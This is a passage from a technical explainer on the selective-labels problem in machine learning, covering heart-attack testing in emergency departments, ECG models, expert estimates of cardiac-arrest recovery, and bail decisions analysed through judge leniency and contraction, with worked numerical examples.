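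The paper describes both rates as significantly above 2%. The appendix repeats the comparison using fifths instead of quarters and finds a rate of 4.2% for patients without an ECG. The standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 8% and includes the 2% guideline. For patients without a troponin test, the rate was 6.3%, with an interval from about 3% to 10%. The troponin result is statistically firmer, but a missing troponin test is weaker evidence than a missing ECG that the doctor suspected nothing, since many of these patients may have had an ECG.

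### Differences between shifts

Researchers can also check whether untested patients needed a test by seeing what happens when similar patients are tested more often. Bail researchers do this by comparing judges, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer did it by comparing triage shifts. A triage nurse who notices that a patient is sweating may mention it to the doctor, so a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on who is on duty. The data included 3,951 shifts with about 62 patients each.

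For each patient, the researchers calculated the testing rate among the other patients on the same shift. They related that rate to deaths and heart-related events over the following year, adjusting for predicted risk and for the hour, weekday, week and year of arrival. On average, patients on high-testing shifts did no better than others, but among patients at high predicted risk, more testing was associated with fewer deaths. In a simulation based on these estimates, moving patients in the highest-risk fifth to the quarter of shifts that tested most lowered their death rate within a year by 2.5 percentage points from 7.7%, or about a third. If the high-risk untested patients had been safe, or too frail for treatment, extra testing should not have helped them.

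The comparison requires patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts to be equally ill. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, race or income, and their average predicted risk differed only slightly. If sicker people had arrived on high-testing shifts, tests on those shifts should have had a higher yield than predicted. The researchers found no sign of this, but the estimate was imprecise.

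It also requires the shift to affect survival only through testing. An alert triage team might also get patients seen sooner or admit more of them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would have helped a broad range of patients, not just those at high risk of a blockage. This reply is not very convincing because patients at high predicted risk of a blockage were also much more likely to die, so they had the most to gain from any improvement in care.

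Differences in skill are another concern. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu attribute 44% of the variation in radiologists' decisions about diagnosing pneumonia to skill, and warn that comparisons based on who handled a case can be highly misleading if they ignore skill. In their data, less skilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more readily because they feared missing a case. If less skilled triage teams likewise ordered more tests, high-testing and low-testing shifts would differ in which patients they tested as well as in how many. At this hospital, teams on high-testing shifts tested more people at every level of predicted risk. They tested 3.0% of the lowest-risk patients and 32.3% of the highest-risk ones, compared with 0.4% and 5.8% on the shifts that tested least. This is somewhat reassuring, but these figures would not reveal differences in skill at choosing among patients with the same predicted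 risk.

The estimated benefit also looks too large. For a patient with a predicted risk of 32%, the average for untested patients in the highest-risk fifth, the published coefficients imply that raising the shift's testing rate by one standard deviation increases the chance of a test by about 1.1 percentage points and reduces the chance of dying within a year by about 0.2 points. That is one death prevented for every five extra tests, in a group where fewer than one in twelve patients died. The paper's own cost calculation implies closer to one death prevented for every fifty tests, because it assumes that 20% of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm. Chance could explain much of the gap, since the standard error of the key coefficient is almost half the size of the coefficient. Other differences in care between shifts could also explain some of it. The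 results are reasonable evidence that more testing would help some high-risk patients, but not that it would cut their deaths by a third.

These results also do not apply to everyone in the high-risk group. Comparing shifts can only measure the benefits of testing for patients whom some shifts would test and others would not. As Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out, it cannot measure the benefits for the kinds of patients whom even the highest-testing shifts leave untested, which is another instance of the overlap problem.

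### How a normal ECG comes to look dangerous

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model overestimated the risk of untested patients but ranked them in roughly the right order, since harm was most common among those with the highest predicted risk. The ECG models that Schubert and colleagues trained on catheterised patients ranked untested patients worse than chance. Their AUC was 0.740 to 0.770 for predicting a procedure to restore blood flow among catheterised patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 for predicting later cardiac events among untested ones. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to forms of heart disease that do not show on an ECG.

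Let H = 1 if a patient has disease that the ECG cannot show, and let h be the share of patients who have it. By definition, h is the same whatever the ECG looks like. For patients with ECG x, let a(x) be the chance that doctors test someone with hidden disease, and b(x) the chance that they test anyone else. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of hidden disease among the tested = h ÷ (1 − h) × a(x) ÷ b(x)

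odds of hidden disease among the untested = h ÷ (1 − h) × (1 − a(x)) ÷ (1 − b(x))

When an ECG is clearly abnormal, doctors test almost everyone, so patients with and without hidden disease are tested at similar rates, and hidden disease is about as common among the tested as in the population. When the ECG is normal, doctors test only if something else worries them, such as severe chest pain. Hidden disease often causes such symptoms, so patients who have it are much more likely to be tested than those who don't. Hidden disease is therefore common among tested patients with normal ECGs and rare among untested ones, even though it is unrelated to the ECG in the population as a whole.

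Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 have hidden disease. Visible disease, the kind an ECG can reveal, affects 20 patients with a normal ECG and 200 with an abnormal one. Doctors test 80% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among those with a normal ECG, 200 have worrying symptoms, of whom 100 have hidden disease and 100 are healthy. Doctors test 80% of these 200 and 5% of the other 800.

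| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Cases among the tested | 81 of 200 (40.5%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Cases among the untested | 39 of 800 (4.9%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 80 of the 100 with hidden disease, so a is 80%. They test 120 of the 900 without it, so b is 13.3% and a ÷ b is 6. The population odds of hidden disease are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9 among the tested, which matches the 80 tested patients with hidden disease and 120 without.

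A model trained on the tested patients would estimate a 40.5% risk for those with a normal ECG and a 30% risk for those with an abnormal one. Both estimates would be correct for tested patients, but among untested patients, the risk is six times as high with an abnormal ECG as with a normal one. The model's AUC would be 0.54 among tested patients and 0.27 among untested patients.

Selective testing reverses the ranking only when, among tested patients, the excess of hidden disease in those with normal ECGs is larger than the excess of visible disease in those with abnormal ones. In the example, hidden disease affects 40% of tested patients with a normal ECG and 10% of those with an abnormal one, a difference of 30 points. Visible disease affects 0.5% and 20% of these groups, a smaller difference of 19.5 points in the other direction.

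In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, the reversal required both selective testing and hidden disease. When 70% of cases were hidden, the model did worse than chance once testing was roughly 60% of the way from random to fully targeted. With fully targeted testing, the reversal appeared once about 35% to 40% of cases were hidden.

### Weighting with and without the doctor's reasons

Inverse-probability weighting seems the natural way to correct for selective testing. Schubert and colleagues used a variant that weights each tested patient by (1 − e) ÷ e, where e is the patient's probability of being tested, so that tested patients represent untested ones.

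If an analyst estimates e from the ECG alone, weighting does not change the estimate in the example. Doctors tested 200 of the 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, so e is 20% and each of the 200 gets a weight of 4. The 81 cases among them become 324 out of 800, which is still 40.5%. Weights based on the ECG can change how much normal ECGs count relative to abnormal ones, but they cannot change the mix of patients who share an ECG, which is the source of the error.

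An analyst who also knows about the symptoms can use the true testing probabilities:

| Tested patients with a normal ECG | Testing probability | Weight | People represented | Cases represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 with symptoms, 80 of them ill | 80% | 0.25 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 without symptoms, 1 of them ill | 5% | 19 | 760 | 19 |
| Total | | | 800 | 39 |

The weighted risk is 39 out of 800, or 4.9%, which is the true figure for the untested. The finished model still needs only the ECG as input, because training uses symptoms only to calculate the weights. But the estimate depends heavily on a single ill patient among the 40 without symptoms.

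The simulation showed the same pattern. The AUC among untested patients was 0.378 without weights, 0.378 with weights based on the model's own input, and 0.638 with weights based on the true testing probabilities. A model trained on visible disease alone, without weights, also reached 0.638, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate than those of the correctly weighted model because it ignored hidden cases.

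### Choosing a target that the ECG can reveal

Correct weights require a record of why doctors ordered each test. Hospitals are more likely to have labels that separate the types of disease, which are needed to predict only visible disease. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk about the emergency department research, Obermeyer (2023) raised the issue of what to predict by asking of AI "which variable is it predicting?", and gave troponin and ST elevation as possible answers. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, had warned that badly measured health data could lead algorithms to reproduce and even magnify existing mistakes.

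To test the choice of prediction target, Schubert and colleagues trained a separate model for each type of acute coronary disease, using ECGs from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone angiography. They then applied the models to patients at an American hospital. An occlusion is a complete or nearly complete blockage of an artery. Heart attacks with ST elevation are defined partly by their appearance on the ECG, while other heart attacks do not always change it. In unstable angina, the heart receives too little blood but shows no measurable muscle damage, and the ECG can be normal. The table gives AUCs, with "events" meaning deaths and serious heart problems within 30 days.

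| What the model learned to predict | That target, in Chongqing | Procedure to restore blood flow, catheterised | Events, catheterised | Events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
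| Any acute coronary disease | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients, the share who suffered an event rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest occlusion scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. For the unstable angina model, the share fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary disease seems to have learned both patterns. Events were common among patients with either its lowest or its highest scores, so overall it ranked patients hardly better than chance.

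The model trained on the broadest target, any acute coronary disease, also had the highest AUC for predicting procedures among catheterised patients. A developer with data only on those patients would therefore have chosen it over the occlusion model, which was far better among untested patients.

An occlusion model is not designed to find unstable angina, so a low score does not rule out heart disease. If hidden forms of disease were more common in one group than another, the model would miss more cases in that group even if it ranked visible disease equally well in both. Schubert and colleagues suggest adding symptoms and blood tests to the inputs when the aim is to predict heart disease more broadly.

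### Are later events a fair stand-in?

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some missed heart disease causes no event within 30 days and that some events have other causes. The problem of other causes looks serious in their data, where an event followed 12.7% of untested visits. The rate in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study was 1.1%, largely because Schubert and colleagues used only patients who had an ECG, while Mullainathan and Obermeyer included people without one and excluded untested patients with signs of heart damage at the visit. A patient with severe infection or kidney failure can have an abnormal ECG and die within a month without a blocked artery. A model could therefore rank patients correctly by their risk of a blockage but poorly by their risk of an event.

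Counting only events with a positive troponin test, or only deaths, gave similar results. For the three models trained on catheterised patients at the American hospital, the AUC among the untested was 0.385 to 0.497 for troponin-positive events and 0.387 to 0.442 for deaths. The result therefore does not depend on one definition, but other serious illnesses can also raise troponin or cause death.

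The results for catheterised patients are more informative because the two outcomes can be compared in the same patients. The model for any acute coronary disease had an AUC of 0.687 for procedures among catheterised patients, 0.573 for events among the same patients, and 0.517 for events among untested patients. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from switching the outcome from procedures to events, and the rest from moving to untested patients. This split is approximate because catheterised patients often receive treatment that prevents events.

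For unstable angina, the ranking was already reversed among catheterised patients (AUC 0.402). This may be partly because unstable angina by definition excludes measurable muscle damage, while the later events include heart attacks with confirmed damage. A model trained to recognise unstable angina may therefore partly learn to recognise patients who are not having a heart attack. Even in Chongqing, where everyone had been tested, the model tended to give patients with acute coronary disease lower scores than patients without it (AUC 0.462). The AUC of 0.310 among untested patients therefore can't be attributed to selective testing alone.

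Schubert and colleagues report this comparison only for the Chongqing models, so it is unknown how much of the drop in the other three, from about 0.75 to between 0.38 and 0.48, came from changing the outcome. The simulation used the same outcome throughout, so it shows that selective testing and hidden disease together can reverse a ranking even when the outcome does not change. The hospital data are consistent with that explanation but do not show how much of the drop it accounts for.

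One could avoid the mismatch by training on an outcome known for everyone. *Electrocardiogram-based machine learning for risk stratification of patients* (2025) evaluated ECG models for predicting death from any cause in patients with chest pain. Deaths are recorded whether or not a doctor ordered a test, so the labels don't depend on who was tested. But such a model may flag patients dying of something catheterisation cannot treat. It may also give low scores to patients who survived because doctors treated them, like the families in Allegheny County whose risk looked low because an investigation had helped them.

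Mullainathan and Obermeyer say that the ideal evidence would come from testing some high-risk patients at random. Doctors would not catheterise a random sample of all emergency patients, but a trial limited to untested patients in the highest-risk fifth would be easier to justify, since their rate of harm is already almost three times the guideline level. The trial would measure how many of them have blockages and whether finding those blockages saves lives, without relying on later events or differences between shifts.

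## Cardiac arrest: asking experts about outcomes that treatment decisions hid

If an emergency patient who never had a heart test fell ill within weeks, that could show that doctors had missed a blockage. Withdrawing life support after a cardiac arrest leaves no such evidence, because the patient dies. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and many patients whose hearts doctors restart remain in a coma. If doctors see no realistic chance that a patient will wake, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and nobody can then find out whether the patient would have recovered.

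Let T = 1 mean that treatment continued long enough to reveal the outcome, and Y = 1 that the patient regains consciousness and leaves hospital alive. Suppose that 100 comatose patients have the same test results and that 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors are pessimistic about these results and withdraw life support from 90 patients, chosen at random. Of the other 10, 2 recover. A model that counts every death as a failure to recover estimates a 2% chance of recovery. If doctors trust that estimate and withdraw support from 98 of the next 100 such patients, a retrained model will estimate a chance of about 0.4%. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy because patients die after support is withdrawn, which makes the predictions look accurate each time.

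This is the untested-as-negative model again. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) describes the model's assumption as ubiquitous in biomedical research. A tested-only model is probably too optimistic about patients with hidden outcomes, because doctors continue treatment mainly for people with better prospects. Weighting also helps little, because overlap fails for patients with clear signs of severe brain damage and the data don't include what families tell doctors about a patient's wishes.

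### A panel estimates the missing outcomes

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts what would have happened to patients whose outcomes were hidden. They studied 2,391 patients treated at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 recovered and 340 either left hospital unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 had hidden outcomes, including 867 whose doctors withdrew life support because the neurological outlook seemed poor. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, and the researchers counted their outcomes as hidden because doctors might have held back some treatments.

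The 38 experts came from several countries and had treated many such patients, published on their care or helped lead large trials. Groups of three or four reviewed each case by video, with the original brain scans and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven answers, from no chance to more likely than not, with ranges such as 1% to 5% in between.

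In 36% of cases, all the experts put the chance at 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to withdraw support. In 16% they all put it above 1%, and in 48% they disagreed about whether it was above 1%. The main result is that at least one expert put the chance above 1% in 64% of cases. That standard is easy to meet, and it gets easier as more experts review each case. In 86% of cases, every expert put the chance below 10%. If the panel is right, most of these patients would not have recovered anyway, but doctors could be nearly certain of that for only about a third of them.

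The panel's accuracy is harder to check. When experts saw 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers typically changed by no more than one step on the scale. Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of them below the 25% to 50% range. This was probably an easy test, because the experts saw these patients' records up to discharge, by which time the patients had woken. A matching set of patients who had survived without waking might have revealed excessive optimism, but the study did not include one. For the hidden cases, the experts knew that the patient had died. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others, perhaps because they shared its habits or knew its patients better.

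### Training on the experts' estimates

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to train and evaluate models. They had 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 68% of whom recovered, and 1,429 with hidden ones. They turned each expert's answer into a number, the top of the chosen range (or 75% for "more likely than not"), and averaged the three to five answers for each patient. Call this average p. Their neural network predicts recovery from nine recorded facts, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, by minimising

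misfit to known outcomes + λ × average of (m̂(X) − p)² over hidden outcomes

The first term is cross-entropy, as in the sepsis method, with an adjustable extra weight on known poor outcomes. If λ is zero, the experts' predictions have no effect, and raising it moves the model's predictions closer to theirs.

The table shows results on patients held out of training. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column is the average distance between the prediction and p. "Trees" are models that combine many small decision trees.

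| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Trees, hidden cases labelled with p | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Trees, hidden cases labelled "no recovery" | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| Network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Network, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
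| Network, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

All six models rank the patients with known outcomes about equally well, so AUC alone gives a developer no reason to prefer one. But for patients whose outcomes were hidden, the models trained only on known outcomes differ from the experts by about 40 percentage points on average. Since the experts mostly put the chance of a good outcome at a few percent, those models must have predicted much higher chances.

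With the strong pull towards the experts, the predictions for known patients score 0.407, much worse than the 0.25 from giving everyone a 50% chance. Even the moderate pull does slightly worse than giving every known patient the average recovery rate of 68%, which would score 0.218. The strong pull also lowered the predictions for the 225 hidden patients whom every expert had put above 1%.

Closeness to the experts' estimates is also a doubtful measure, because a model can score well on it by assuming that no hidden patient would have recovered, which is the assumption the panel was meant to replace. Trees trained with every hidden patient labelled "no recovery" came closer to the experts than trees trained on the experts' own averages, and the same was true of the two other kinds of tabular model that Shen and colleagues tried. This is probably because most patients with known outcomes recovered,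 which raises all the predictions, and the false "no recovery" labels offset the increase.

Shen and colleagues present the conflict between the last two columns as a choice that designers must make, but some of it arises because the model gives the same estimate to two different groups of patients. Suppose that 100 patients share the same nine recorded facts. Treatment continues for 40, and 27 of them recover. The experts, who have seen the scans, give the other 60 a 5% chance of recovery, which implies 3 more recoveries. A new patient with the same nine facts therefore has a 30% chance. This estimate is too low for the first 40 patients and too high for the other 60, but it is the right one until someone looks at the scans. Giving the model the scans and EEGs would probably ease the conflict more than any choice of λ.

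The choice of labels can greatly change an individual patient's prediction. Schoeffer and colleagues compared ten ways of handling the hidden outcomes, using a slightly different selection of patients from the same hospital. All ten had an average AUC between 0.921 and 0.927 on known outcomes. But the share of hidden patients with a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less was 30% for the tested-only model, 52% when withdrawal counted as proof of no recovery, and 0.6% when the most optimistic expert supplied the label. For 323 patients, about a fifth of those with hidden outcomes, one method put the chance at 1% or less and another put it above 10%. Recalibrating the models would not remove the disagreement, because the models also ranked patients differently. One patient had a chance of over 70% according to the model using the most optimistic expert labels, and under 5% according to a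 model that copied the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome. For another patient, the two predictions were reversed.

### Treating unanimous decisions as labels

Few organisations could pay for the more than 1,000 hours of expert time that the panel took, but many have records of what their own experts decided. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed using these records in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Where experts all decide alike, overlap fails, but their agreement may itself indicate what the hidden outcomes would have been. The method has four steps:

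1. Train a model on everyone to predict the experts' decision. No labels are missing here, because every case has a decision.
2. Pick out the hidden cases whose predicted chance of being observed is below a small threshold, such as 5%.
3. Label those cases with the outcome that the decision implies. A call that hotline workers almost always screen out, for example, counts as a child who is not at risk.
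4. Add these cases to the ones with observed outcomes and train the risk model, using inverse-probability weighting for whatever selection remains.

The researchers tried this on data from the Allegheny County hotline. The outcome was whether a child went into foster care within two years, which the data show only for calls that workers screened in, so T = 1 has the opposite meaning from the earlier child welfare example. On the real data, adding the expert labels changed almost nothing, because few calls were nearly certain to be screened out. The researchers then altered the data so that every call with a predicted chance of screening in of 90% or less counted as both screened out and harmless. A model trained only on observed outcomes then misjudged many screened-out calls. Checking it on observed cases did not reveal this error, but adding the expert labels corrected it. However, the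 alteration guaranteed that the workers were right about these calls, so the experiment cannot show how often workers are right when they all agree.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* addresses a practical gap in this method. Usually only one worker decides each case, and a decision may be predictable merely because one worker with firm habits handles all the cases of that kind. The later method therefore calculates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. It accepts a case as consistent only if no worker has much influence, or if the influence is spread over several workers who mostly shift the prediction in the same direction.

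On 46,544 hotline calls, a model trained only on foster care placements gave too little priority to families who later received services or whose allegations investigators confirmed. Adding labels from consistent decisions improved precision for both groups, with little loss in predicting placement. This is evidence that call workers recognise risks that placement does not capture. But the evaluation used only calls that workers had screened in, so it does not test the original idea. The calls that every worker would screen out, where overlap fails and the labels matter most, still had no outcomes. Investigators at the same agency may also share the call workers' views about which families need attention.

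### Knowledge or shared pessimism?

When doctors withdraw life support from every patient with a certain test result, the records look the same whether the doctors were right or too pessimistic. Asking more experts does not show which is true if they all learned from similar deaths. The best evidence comes from places where doctors kept treating patients with that result.

In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All had been in a coma for at least three days, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability. The researchers checked four standard warning signs: missing eye reflexes, a severely abnormal EEG, no brain response to stimulation of a nerve in the arm,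 and a high blood level of a protein from damaged nerve cells.

| Warning signs | Good outcomes, signs in first week | Good outcomes, signs in first two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 of 18 | 1 of 16 |
| Two or more | 1 of 15 | 0 of 16 |

Each column uses the latest result available in its period. The last cell supports the experts' pessimism about patients with several bad signs that persist into the second week. Goetze and colleagues report that Korean and Italian studies, where withdrawal had little or no influence, also found no false alarms for pairs of signs. On their own, 16 poor outcomes out of 16 are compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 17%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take roughly 300 in a row. Doctors and families also knew the test results, which could have affected later care.

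The same data give reason not to rely on single early signs. At the American hospital, the median time from arrest to withdrawal of life support for neurological reasons was 76 hours. By that point, most of the German patients had not yet had the tests that proved most reliable. Doctors also sometimes withdraw support when the signs are unclear. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports early limits on treatment for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. A unanimous label is therefore easier to defend for some kinds of patient than for others, and a threshold on the predicted decision cannot distinguish between them.

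### When experts share a prejudice

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have the same test results, and 20 in each would recover. Doctors continue treatment for 40 patients in group A, chosen at random, and 8 recover. They think group B's chances are poor and continue treatment for only 2. A tested-only model that ignores group would correctly estimate everyone's chance of recovery at about 20%. If the consistency method includes group in its model of decisions, it finds that group B's chance of being observed is 2%, labels the other 98 patients "no recovery" and estimates a chance of recovery close to zero. If the model of decisions leaves group out, everyone's chance of being observed is 21% and the method adds no labels. With real data, however, other features may reveal the group.

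The 5% threshold protects against milder prejudice. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* tested this by simulating 20 experts who decide which emergency patients get priority. A model trained on observed outcomes alone had an AUC of 0.795. The last column shows how much the expert labels lowered the share of women given priority, relative to the share of men.

| Simulated prejudice | AUC with expert labels | Change for women relative to men |
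|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.816 | −10 points |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.807 | −19 points |
| One expert sees 95% of women and turns them all away | 0.801 | −21 points |
| All experts turn away every woman | 0.602 | −59 points |

The method copied prejudice only in its most complete form, which leaves no observed outcomes to contradict it. The paper suggests treating a large change in the last column as a warning. This might catch prejudice against all women, but prejudice against a small group, or against women with one particular complaint, would barely change the overall figure. A large change may also be a correction if the observed outcomes had understated one group's needs. In the hotline data, 40.5% of all calls involved a Black child, and expert labels raised the share among top-ranked calls only from 48.8% to 50.0%.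 The labels added little to the existing difference, but this does not show that the difference was justified.

The cardiac arrest panel cannot answer the question for race, because the hospital's records did not identify race reliably. Outcomes were hidden for about 60% of both women and men but, as with sepsis tests, equal rates do not prove equal treatment. Researchers could give experts the same case with only the patient's age, sex or race changed. A difference in the experts' answers would show that group membership affects their judgement, but not which answer is closer to the truth. To find that out, researchers need patients from the group in question whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis. If there are none, labelling the group's hidden outcomes "unknown" is safer than treating the experts' agreement as data.

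## Bail decisions: using differences between judges

When experts treat every case of some kind alike, we cannot tell from their records whether they are right. Bail judges, however, disagree a great deal. At an early hearing, the judge either releases the defendant until trial or sets bail, which keeps anyone who cannot pay in jail. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) studied a court where some judges released more than 90% of defendants without bail and others released only 50%. Overall, the judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about half the time, the same rate as for older defendants who had missed only one.

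This disagreement is useful because in many courts a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty. If that assignment is random, strict and lenient judges see the same mix of people, even on characteristics that nobody recorded. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the court finds out whether they come back.

Economists call this a leniency design. *Leniency Designs* (2025) gives its two requirements: judges are assigned at random, and they affect the outcome only through their decisions. The judge is then an *instrument*, as vouchers were in the HIV surveys and triage shifts were in the heart attack study. Below, Z is the judge, T = 1 means the judge released the defendant, and Y = 1 means the defendant would miss court if released.

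### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a way to compare a model with judges without estimating any missing outcomes. The method, called *contraction*, starts from the most lenient judge's released defendants and shrinks that group:

1. Take everyone the most lenient judge released.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Starting with the riskiest, move people to jail on paper until the share of the judge's whole caseload still free matches a stricter judge's release rate.
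4. Count the missed court dates among those still free, and divide by the caseload.
5. Compare the result with the stricter judge's missed court dates per defendant seen.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss court. To match the strict judge's number of releases, we use the model to choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 9 of those 20 had missed court, then 9 of the remaining 70 missed court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 70. The lenient judge released all 70 of the defendants the model would release, so we know their outcomes even if the judges saw things they didn't record.

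The comparison only works up to the lenient judge's release rate, so these records don't show how the model would do if it released 95 people. With only 100 defendants per judge, a difference of 3 could easily be due to chance, so the method needs a lenient judge with a large caseload or a pool of lenient judges.

Another limit is that contraction keeps the 10 people jailed by the lenient judge in jail, so it tests the model working after a lenient judge rather than the model alone. If the model ranked all 100 defendants itself, it might release 5 of those 10 and jail 5 more of the others instead. If the lenient judge had noticed something alarming about the 5 released, and all of them would miss court but only 1 of the 5 jailed in their place would, the model's total would be 9 − 1 + 5 = 13, which is worse than the strict judge's.

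Contraction also only evaluates a model after it has been trained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* contrasts this with its own method, which supplies training labels for cases where experts agree and differences between judges therefore provide no information.

### New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known application. The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City from 2008 to 2013, and set aside about 203,000 for a final check. In the rest, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. New York law required judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers trained their model to predict it from the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex. They call missing court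 "crime" for short, which makes their headline results easy to misread.

A version of contraction sorted judges into fifths by leniency and compared them within the same borough and period. The extra people jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the next-riskiest. If stricter judges had followed the model's ranking, they could have prevented as many missed court dates while jailing only 48% as many extra people.

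Contraction cannot evaluate a policy that frees people whom every judge would jail, so for a citywide simulation the researchers imputed outcomes, assuming that unrecorded information made no difference. In the simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk reduced missed court dates by 24.7% (from about 11 to 8.5 per 100 defendants) with the same number in jail. It could instead reduce the number in jail by 41.9% (from about 26 to 15 per 100 defendants) with no more missed court dates.

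The model's first gain is about 2.8 fewer missed court dates per 100 defendants. Of those 100, it can free at most the 26 whom judges had jailed, so imputation error would erase the gain only if the freed defendants missed court at a rate at least 11 percentage points above the imputed one. The error would have to be larger if the model freed fewer than 26. An error this large is possible if judges are very good at spotting risk that the records omit, but their other decisions make such skill hard to believe. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released were observed to miss court.

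A court whose judges all release defendants at similar rates cannot use contraction to check its imputed outcomes. For such cases, *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) adds a hypothetical unrecorded factor that affects both the judge's decision and the chance of missing court, then examines how much the estimated risks depend on it. As with Γ in the housing example, the analyst has to decide how strong such a factor could be.

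Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated the policy with different racial constraints. All the rules in this table jail the same number of people.

| Release rule | Change in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model, no constraint | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Model, racial shares matched to judges' | −24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
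| Model, equal release rates for all groups | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

The unconstrained model slightly raised the Black share of those jailed, even though it did not use race. Equalising release rates reduced the gain by less than a tenth. But neither column of racial shares shows whether the rule treats people with the same risk alike.

The simulation also replaces judges, whereas most courts that use a risk score only show it to them. D'Amour welcomes newer methods by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating scores used this way under selective labels. They studied a Wisconsin court that showed judges a risk score in randomly chosen cases, and found that the score did not make decisions more accurate and that following it alone would generally have been worse than leaving judges to decide. This does not contradict the simulation, because the Wisconsin tool was a simple points score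 rather than a machine-learning model. But a gain in simulation may not carry over to a court that uses a different tool and lets judges overrule it.

### Training on the judges' disagreements

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use judge assignment to train a model. They show that, under a condition explained below, the risk among all defendants with recorded features X is

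P(Y=1 | X) = Cov(T × Y, Z | X) ÷ Cov(T, Z | X)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. With only two judges, the formula reduces to the extra missed court dates under the lenient judge divided by the extra releases. In the contraction example, this is (18 − 12) ÷ (90 − 70) = 30%.

This is the risk of the people about whom the two judges disagree, and it may differ from the risk of other defendants. In this example, each judge sees 200 defendants with identical records. Half seem settled in court and have a 10% risk, and the other half seem agitated and have a 50% risk, so the true average is 30%. The judges notice the difference but do not record it.

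| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released, of 100 settled defendants | 90 | 100 |
| Released, of 100 agitated defendants | 40 | 70 |
| Total released | 130 | 170 |
| Missed court dates | 9 + 20 = 29 | 10 + 35 = 45 |

A tested-only model would estimate 22% from the strict judge's cases and 26% from the lenient judge's, both below the true 30%. The formula gives (45 − 29) ÷ (170 − 130) = 40%, which is too high and further from the true rate than either estimate, because three quarters of the extra releases are agitated defendants. If the strict judge had instead released 80 settled and 50 agitated defendants, the lenient judge would have released 20 more of each kind, and the formula would give exactly 30%.

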